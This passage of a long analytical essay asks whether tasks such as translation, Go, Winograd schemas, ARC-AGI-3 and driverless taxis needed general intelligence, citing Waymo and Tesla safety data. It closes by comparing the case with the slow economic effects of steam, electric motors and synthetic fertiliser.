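His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer a judge's questions as a person would. The test is AI-complete because the judge may ask anything, so a program can turn any AI problem into a question for it. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chess position holds too little information to encode every such problem. Programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, because a machine that could write any program could write one that passes the Turing test. It may not be AI-complete, because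 people may not be able to solve every programming problem.

This doesn't establish a complexity class like NP, which is defined in terms of an idealised computer, because nobody can specify exactly what the human oracle would answer. The result for the Turing test also follows almost directly from letting the judge ask anything. Yampolskiy lists many other tasks, including translation and vision, only as likely candidates and gives no conversion for them. The definition also applies only to machines that solve every instance of a problem, so a translator that was right 99% of the time would not count.

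Luis von Ahn and colleagues had earlier defined a problem as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is hard. Yampolskiy points out that this makes hardness a matter of consensus. LessWrong's *AI-complete* notes that people usually use the term just to convey how difficult a task seems.

### The box in the pen

One of the earliest arguments of this kind came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages use different words for the two. Readers understand that it means a playpen here because they know roughly how big pens, playpens and toy boxes are.

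Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the world. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical", because it would take a universal encyclopedia and people know endlessly many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

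He also warned against taking partial success as a sign that the rest would be easy. A program might cut the possible readings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but choosing the right one could take far more work than narrowing them to eighty. He recommended that machines produce drafts and people correct them. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and said that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified translator, even for scientific texts.

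Specialised translation programs became widely useful in the 2000s, and improved again when Google switched to neural networks in 2016. They still often mistranslated sentences that depended on everyday knowledge. Large language models, trained on all kinds of text, can handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation contest, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems for most language pairs.

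Good translation takes knowledge of things like playpens, as Bar-Hillel argued, but language models pick up much of that knowledge by learning to predict words. He wrongly thought machines could not acquire it, apparently because he assumed that somebody would have to write it all down. Weaver's suggestion works much better than Bar-Hillel expected when a system has first learned from billions of other sentences.

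### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but that any such program would have general intelligence and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a task and survey it, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to chess.

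Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It worked mainly by calculating sequences of moves and replies, at 200 million operations a second according to the Washington Examiner. Davis observed in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer questions about whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even about what checkmate was.

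Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won an earlier match, in 1996, by working out and exploiting Deep Blue's weaknesses, which required the view from above that Hofstadter had described. Kasparov's defeat a year later weakened this example. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract is far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but Hofstadter's prediction was about chess, not about what else a player can do.

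Go seemed more likely than chess to need general intelligence. An average chess position allows about 35 moves and an average Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also much harder in Go to write a rule for working out who is winning. Strong players talk about shape and intuition. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

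In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. One neural network suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves in a typical position, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself. It could do nothing except play Go, but it had acquired something like the intuition that the game requires.

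### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test in 2011 that was meant to be harder to pass by brute calculation. It uses pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Changing one word changes the answer, so grammar is no help. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. They are closely related to Bar-Hillel's problem. "Trophy" is masculine in French and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to work out which one "it" means to choose the right pronoun.

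Levesque argued that if a machine answered a series of these questions correctly, it would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90% on the main collection of schemas. They took RoBERTa, a language model trained on a wide range of text, and trained it further on thousands of similar puzzles.

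The same researchers also found reason to doubt that the model had common sense. They had written about 44,000 new puzzles, called WinoGrande, and used a program to remove many that could be solved by word associations. On these, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accepted that machines had passed the test but did not think the machines had mastered common-sense reasoning.

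### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at any fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He designed ARC-AGI to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

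Version 3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward notes that it selects. In the adapted one, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, condensed when the record gets long. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with later ones from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

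| | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2% | |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the set-up for Astra's 99.9% score. The set-up certainly mattered, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an older model. But even without the adapted set-up, Astra scored far above anything available in March, so the models must have improved too. It also seems fair to let a model remember its own reasoning, since human players remember theirs. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

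General-purpose models got the top scores on version 3, but much narrower programs can solve some of the puzzles in the older versions. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on only the puzzles. Training took an hour and a half, and the model scored 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on version 2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on version 2's public puzzles with a program that has no neural network. Version 2 came out only in 2025, so specialised programs may not have reached their limit.

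### Narrow and broad solutions

The table groups the five cases by the kind of system that first succeeded.

| Task | Claim or test | What succeeded | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow systems** | | | |
| Champion chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 18 years |
| Champion Go | Hut, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 19 years |
| **Broadly trained language models** | | | |
| Open-ended translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Large language models, early 2020s | About 60 years |
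| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | RoBERTa, 2019 | 8 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, March 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (adapted set-up) | 8 months |

Hofstadter argued mainly from how people play chess. They use general intelligence to play it well, so he expected that a champion program would need it too. But programs turned out to be able to play games well without general intelligence, because the rules are complete and a program can play millions of games with very few resources.

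Bar-Hillel and Levesque argued that a sentence can be about anything, so interpreting it can require knowledge of any subject. The systems that succeeded had learned from text about almost everything, which partly supports this argument. But RoBERTa was far from having general intelligence. It could not hold a conversation, let alone learn most jobs. Its success suggests that the schemas required broad knowledge, which a system can have without being able to do much with it.

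The five famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed, and the table omits tasks that machines still cannot do, such as tidying a stranger's house. The early success of a broad model also does not prove that a narrow one could never have done the same task.

### Does a task stop counting once a machine can do it?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Hofstadter popularised one version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

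McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. McDermott argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. McDermott also admitted telling students the year before that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

The usual reply to the complaint is that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was designed to measure. There is good evidence that this happens, including the drop from 90% to 79% on WinoGrande. It has also happened in Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats any human. He used a strategy that another program had discovered, which involved slowly surrounding a group of stones, a threat that most human players would notice.

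One way to tell a fair reply from an excuse is to check what people said before the machine succeeded. Hofstadter had predicted that a champion chess program would also be able to do other things, such as discuss poetry. Deep Blue could not, so he had good reason to change his mind about chess. Chollet said in 2024, well before models mastered the third version of ARC-AGI, that passing the benchmark would not make a system an AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, therefore had a precedent for calling Astra's result impressive but no proof of AGI. He expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version, which Faisal says will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

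Hofstadter later stopped explaining the successes away. In a 2023 interview with Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*), he listed chess, Go, translation and poetry, and said some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind.

The benefits of AI depend little on whether a successful machine deserves to be called intelligent. A drug works just as well if the program that designed it understood nothing. How the machine succeeded matters a great deal, though, because a shortcut may fail when conditions change, as KataGo's play did.

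### Is curing a disease AI-complete?

Curing Alzheimer's disease is not currently AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definition, because no person knows how to do it and so the human oracle can't either. It might still be AI-hard if people could use a machine that finds cures to pass the Turing test, but this looks impossible for a single disease. The machine would only output treatments, so people couldn't use it to answer questions about poetry, just as they can't use a chess program to do so.

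Doing all of science would be AI-hard. Predicting what a typical person would say next in a conversation is a question for psychology, so a machine that could answer every scientific question could pass the Turing test. But curing most diseases takes only part of science, which fits Yampolskiy's belief that narrow tools could bring most of the benefits. However, the definition of AI-hard only compares problems with one another, and it doesn't show what abilities a machine would need to find a cure.

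The history of the five tasks shows that the general intelligence of human scientists is weak evidence that a cure requires it, since the same reasoning failed for chess and Go. A stronger argument that it does would identify a step in medical research where the relevant knowledge could come from anywhere. Unlike predicting how two proteins fit together, finding out why a drug fails in some patients could be such a step, because the reason might be their genes, their diet, a mistake in the hospital's records, or that they stopped taking the pills. For steps like these, the history of the five tasks favours broadly trained models, though not necessarily ones that can do everything a person can.

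The record on these tasks is a much weaker guide to how quickly a cure would come. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself, and a model can retry an ARC-AGI game within minutes, but nobody can repeat a year-long drug trial that quickly.

Bar-Hillel's advice about translation may also apply to medicine. Machines could not handle the last few difficult sentences, which ruled out fully automatic translation but not translation with a human editor. In drug research, laboratory tests and trials fill some of the editor's role. A program that suggests ten drug targets can be wrong about nine and still lead to a cure if researchers can afford to test all ten.

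## Rare situations on the road

Unlike chess and Go, driving has no complete set of rules. A driver may come across a mattress in the fast lane, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a flooded street. Nobody could list every situation like these, yet most people cope the first time they face one. Driverless cars therefore provide a test of the claim that handling a long tail of odd situations requires general intelligence. The data on driverless cars are also much better than the data on the long tail of laboratory tasks, because regulators require companies to report crashes.

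### Claims that driving needs general intelligence

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work computers would struggle to do. They argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google announced that its cars were driving themselves through California traffic, with a person ready to take over.

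In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made an argument that fits modern cars better. She argued that systems that learn from examples are weakest where examples are scarce, and that people handle those cases with common sense, which machines lacked. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter in July 2021 that generalised self-driving requires "solving a large part of real-world AI".

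Musk's claim is weaker than it may sound, because a large part of real-world AI is still much less than everything a person can do. Yampolskiy counts driving among the jobs that narrow tools can do. John Krafcik, then chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, said in 2018 that self-driving cars would always have some constraints. If Krafcik was right, a car might need general intelligence to drive everywhere but not to provide a useful taxi service.

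### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The rate for all of them together is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\text{ per mile}$$

If a situation occurs once every 10,000 miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about every nine months. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet it about 400 times a week. Waymo reported driving slightly more than 4 million miles a week in 2026.

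Whether all this driving prepares the fleet for the next odd situation depends on how many kinds there are. If a car meets a given kind once in d miles, the share of kinds that a fleet has met at least once after m miles is about

$$1-e^{-m/d}$$

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table applies the formula to that distance.

| Kinds of odd situation | Miles between meetings with each kind | Miles between odd situations of any kind | Share of kinds the fleet has met |
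|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | Practically all |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 24% |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 | 2.7% |

Odd situations are equally common in every row. If there were a thousand kinds, engineers could collect examples of each and test the software on them. But with a million kinds, almost every odd situation would be new to the fleet, so the cars would need responses that work for things nobody has recorded. The argument for general intelligence depends on real roads being more like the bottom row. Even then, many kinds of situation may need the same response. Braking for a fallen mattress or ladder, for example, doesn't require knowing what either is for.

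Rare events also make safety hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the number of miles without a death needed for confidence C is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

US drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate that low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

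Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but that distance is enough under the calculation only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that crash counts against Waymo, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner.

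### Limits, maps and people on call

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision but drive only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

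Waymo chooses those conditions partly to avoid situations its cars can't handle. A car that never leaves Phoenix is unlikely to drive through snow. Before opening in a new city, Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The software can then compare what the sensors detect with the map. After opening, Waymo enlarges the service area in steps. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

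Simulation lets engineers test driving software on events that are too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

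If the software can't find a safe way forward, the car can stop, preferably out of the way of traffic. It can also send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers it or suggests a route. The assistant gives advice, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In February 2026 Waymo told the US senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The service therefore still relies on human general intelligence, but with only one assistant on duty for every 40 or more cars.

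### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers every driverless mile through June 2026 except those on freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag inflating in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

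Waymo's researchers counted its crashes using the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. They took the human figures from police records in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. It can't adjust for the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and tired ones.

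The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than people did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way.

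These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use, but they say much less about rare situations. Suppose that 99 of every 100 human crashes happen in ordinary situations and one happens in an odd situation. If a driverless car avoided 90% of the ordinary crashes but had ten times as many of the odd ones, it would have about 20 crashes for every 100 human ones:

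$$99\times0.1+1\times10=19.9$$

That is an 80% reduction, close to Waymo's figure for injuries, even though the car is far worse than people at handling the unexpected. Judging how well the cars handle rare situations requires looking at individual failures.

### School buses and a power cut

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo also designs its cars not to hold up buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

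School buses are common, but this situation was unusual because two sensible rules conflicted. A person who knows why the bus has stopped would resolve the conflict easily. Waymo changed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. Schools in Austin reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal safety board, is investigating others from January 2026.

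In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. The agency says most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Later changes may therefore have helped.

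A power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's remote assistance. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. The company then gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay.

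A calculation with invented figures shows why the system failed. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, 50 assistants are busy on average, and a team of 70 can cope. If a power cut makes 1,000 of those cars ask ten questions an hour while the rest still ask one, 200 assistants are needed. Human backup is cheap when unusual situations happen to different cars at different times, but a power cut affects a whole city at once.

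### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but did not stop, and the water swept it away. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

Freeways have been harder. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In a separate case, a car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing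 traffic.

California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

The construction zones are poor evidence that the tail of rare situations consists of thousands of different surprises, because Waymo had known about this one kind of situation for months and had already issued a recall for it. Its immediate remedy, as with the floods, was to restrict where or when the cars drive, which made the service safer but less useful. These freeway failures did not affect the crash comparison, because it leaves out freeways.

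### Tesla's attempt to drive anywhere

Tesla has tried to avoid depending on detailed maps. Its cars rely on cameras, without the laser scanners that Waymo uses, and on a neural network trained on video from customers' cars. The company wants a system that can drive on roads it has never seen. In most Teslas that use this software, the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Even the company's driverless taxis serve limited areas and have remote operators.

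Tesla's driverless Cybercab service began in Austin in September 2026. The cars crashed eight times in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two crashes that caused injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. NHTSA is also considering a petition that accuses Tesla's taxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes linked to that complaint.

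These numbers are too small for a fair comparison with Waymo. Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's crashes have risen faster than its mileage and that remote operators stepped in five times. Tesla says its driver-assistance software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but that figure is for a person and the software driving together.

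If Tesla eventually matches Waymo's safety record without the maps and boundaries, that would be better evidence against the need for general intelligence than anything Waymo has done, because a car that could drive on any road would still be unable to do any other job.

### What carries over to research

Cars without general intelligence have already carried passengers safely on millions of journeys, but nobody has yet shown that such cars can drive everywhere without help. Waymo's software is also less narrow than it used to be. In December 2025 the company described a component, trained using the general-purpose model Gemini, that helps interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. As with translation and Winograd schemas, the car needs some broad knowledge but still does only one job.

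Research tools can use several of the same methods. Scientists can restrict a program to one class of protein, much as Waymo restricts its cars to certain streets. A program can also stop more safely in a laboratory than a car can on a freeway. Researchers can tolerate many wrong suggestions, but a taxi that chose badly one time in ten would be useless.

Waymo's use of people may also be a useful model. IIHS notes that drivers who have to supervise partly automated cars get tired and trust the system too much. Waymo's assistants respond to questions from the cars instead of watching every journey. Scientists could work the same way if their software reliably recognised when it needed help, but the flooded road in San Antonio shows how hard that is, because the car detected the water and drove in anyway.

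Driving gives AI developers other advantages that much of research does not. A fleet drives millions of miles a week, and video often shows a mistake at once. Engineers can also simulate a street far more accurately than researchers can simulate a patient. A drug developer may wait years to learn that a prediction was wrong, and then has only one new example to learn from.

A taxi company loses little by keeping its cars away from anything strange, but a laboratory that ignored strange results could miss a discovery like penicillin. Somebody has to investigate those results, which takes much longer than advising on a car. One part-time assistant could give a minute of advice on each of 400 cars a week, but if 400 laboratory results a week each needed a three-month experiment, about 5,200 experiments would be running at any time.

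## Past technologies that changed the world without general intelligence

A steam engine only turns heat into motion, a vaccine protects against one disease or a few, and a fertiliser plant makes one basic chemical. Defenders of narrow AI can point out that these inventions changed how most people live without having any intelligence. How well this supports their case depends on how long the changes took and who did the thinking.

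### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, an idea Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Such technologies spread across many industries, keep improving, and make further inventions more worthwhile. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved some energy but also let engineers design more efficient factories.

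In "general-purpose technology", "general" describes how many uses people find for the technology. An electric motor can only turn a shaft. It drives looms, lifts and fans because engineers built a different machine around it for each use, whereas a general intelligence could learn a new job. Like the motor, a narrow AI system could become a general-purpose technology. For example, a program that predicted the properties of any material would be useful to makers of batteries, bridges and artificial hips, even if it could do nothing else.

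The category is loose. David and Wright mention a list that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and worry that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to British growth in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). For each period, he added up two effects:

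$$\text{contribution} = s\,k + c$$

Here s is the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, k is the yearly growth in steam power per worker, and c is the yearly saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP. Between 1870 and 1910, s was 2.2% and k was 3.9%, so their product was about 0.09 percentage points a year. The cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved 1.84% of GDP over the forty years, so c was about 0.05 points a year. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

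| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing for sixty years after Watt's patent. Crafts (2004) puts the peak of its contribution about a hundred years after the invention. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so waterwheels remained cheaper for many mills. In 1830 steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines used much less coal but needed stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

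These estimates leave out some indirect effects, such as the growth of industrial cities around better engines. Crafts thinks these effects also came mostly after 1850, so counting them would probably not change the timing. The estimates also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested the money in something else.

Steam is a weaker example of a transformative tool than it first appears, because the steam engine added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in the early nineteenth century. But Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses the whole industrial revolution as a benchmark, and most of that change must have come from other sources, including many separate improvements in spinning, ironmaking and other trades. This supports the idea that many limited tools can add up to a transformation, as long as people keep inventing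 them.

### From one shaft to a motor for every machine

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories did not gain much from it until the 1920s. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how they changed over:

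1. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were working. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.
2. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms.
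3. In the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a group that they weren't using. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors in this way.
4. Finally, factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up the shafts.

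Early salesmen promised lower coal bills, but fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making something. The larger gain came from reorganising the work. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were early adopters, so their results may not have been typical.

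Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing, measured against both labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Besides electricity, they also credit changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and wages had risen sharply, so employers had more reason to hire carefully and keep experienced workers.

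By 1904 most engineers who wrote about the subject expected nearly all large tools to get their own motors, so the delay was not mainly due to a lack of ideas. The old factories still worked, and replacing them early did not pay. Electricity from power companies also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

Computers followed a somewhat similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Yet by the estimates Crafts uses for comparison, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, already well above steam's peak, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. Large effects can evidently arrive faster than they did with steam. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, conclude that electricity spread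 more widely than computing, but computing seems more revolutionary.

### Fertiliser and smallpox vaccine

Synthetic fertiliser may be the best historical example for defenders of narrow tools, because it depends on one reaction:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

Crops need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia, which plants can use once it is in the soil, by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure and temperature. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process. They tested thousands of catalysts, worked out how to stop hydrogen from cracking the steel reactor, and opened a factory in 1913.

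Few inventions have done more for people than the Haber-Bosch process. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil estimated in 2001 that about 40% of the world's people depended on it for food. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the figure at 48%, or more than three billion people. Such estimates compare the food farmers produce with what they could produce without synthetic nitrogen, so they depend on diets and farming methods. Without the process, people would probably have eaten less meat and planted more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, so fewer people would have gone hungry than the percentages suggest.

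The process took decades to have this effect. Most of the growth in fertiliser use came after the Second World War, and in much of Asia and Latin America it depended on new varieties of wheat and rice. Traditional varieties grew too tall and fell over when given a lot of nitrogen, so breeders developed shorter ones.

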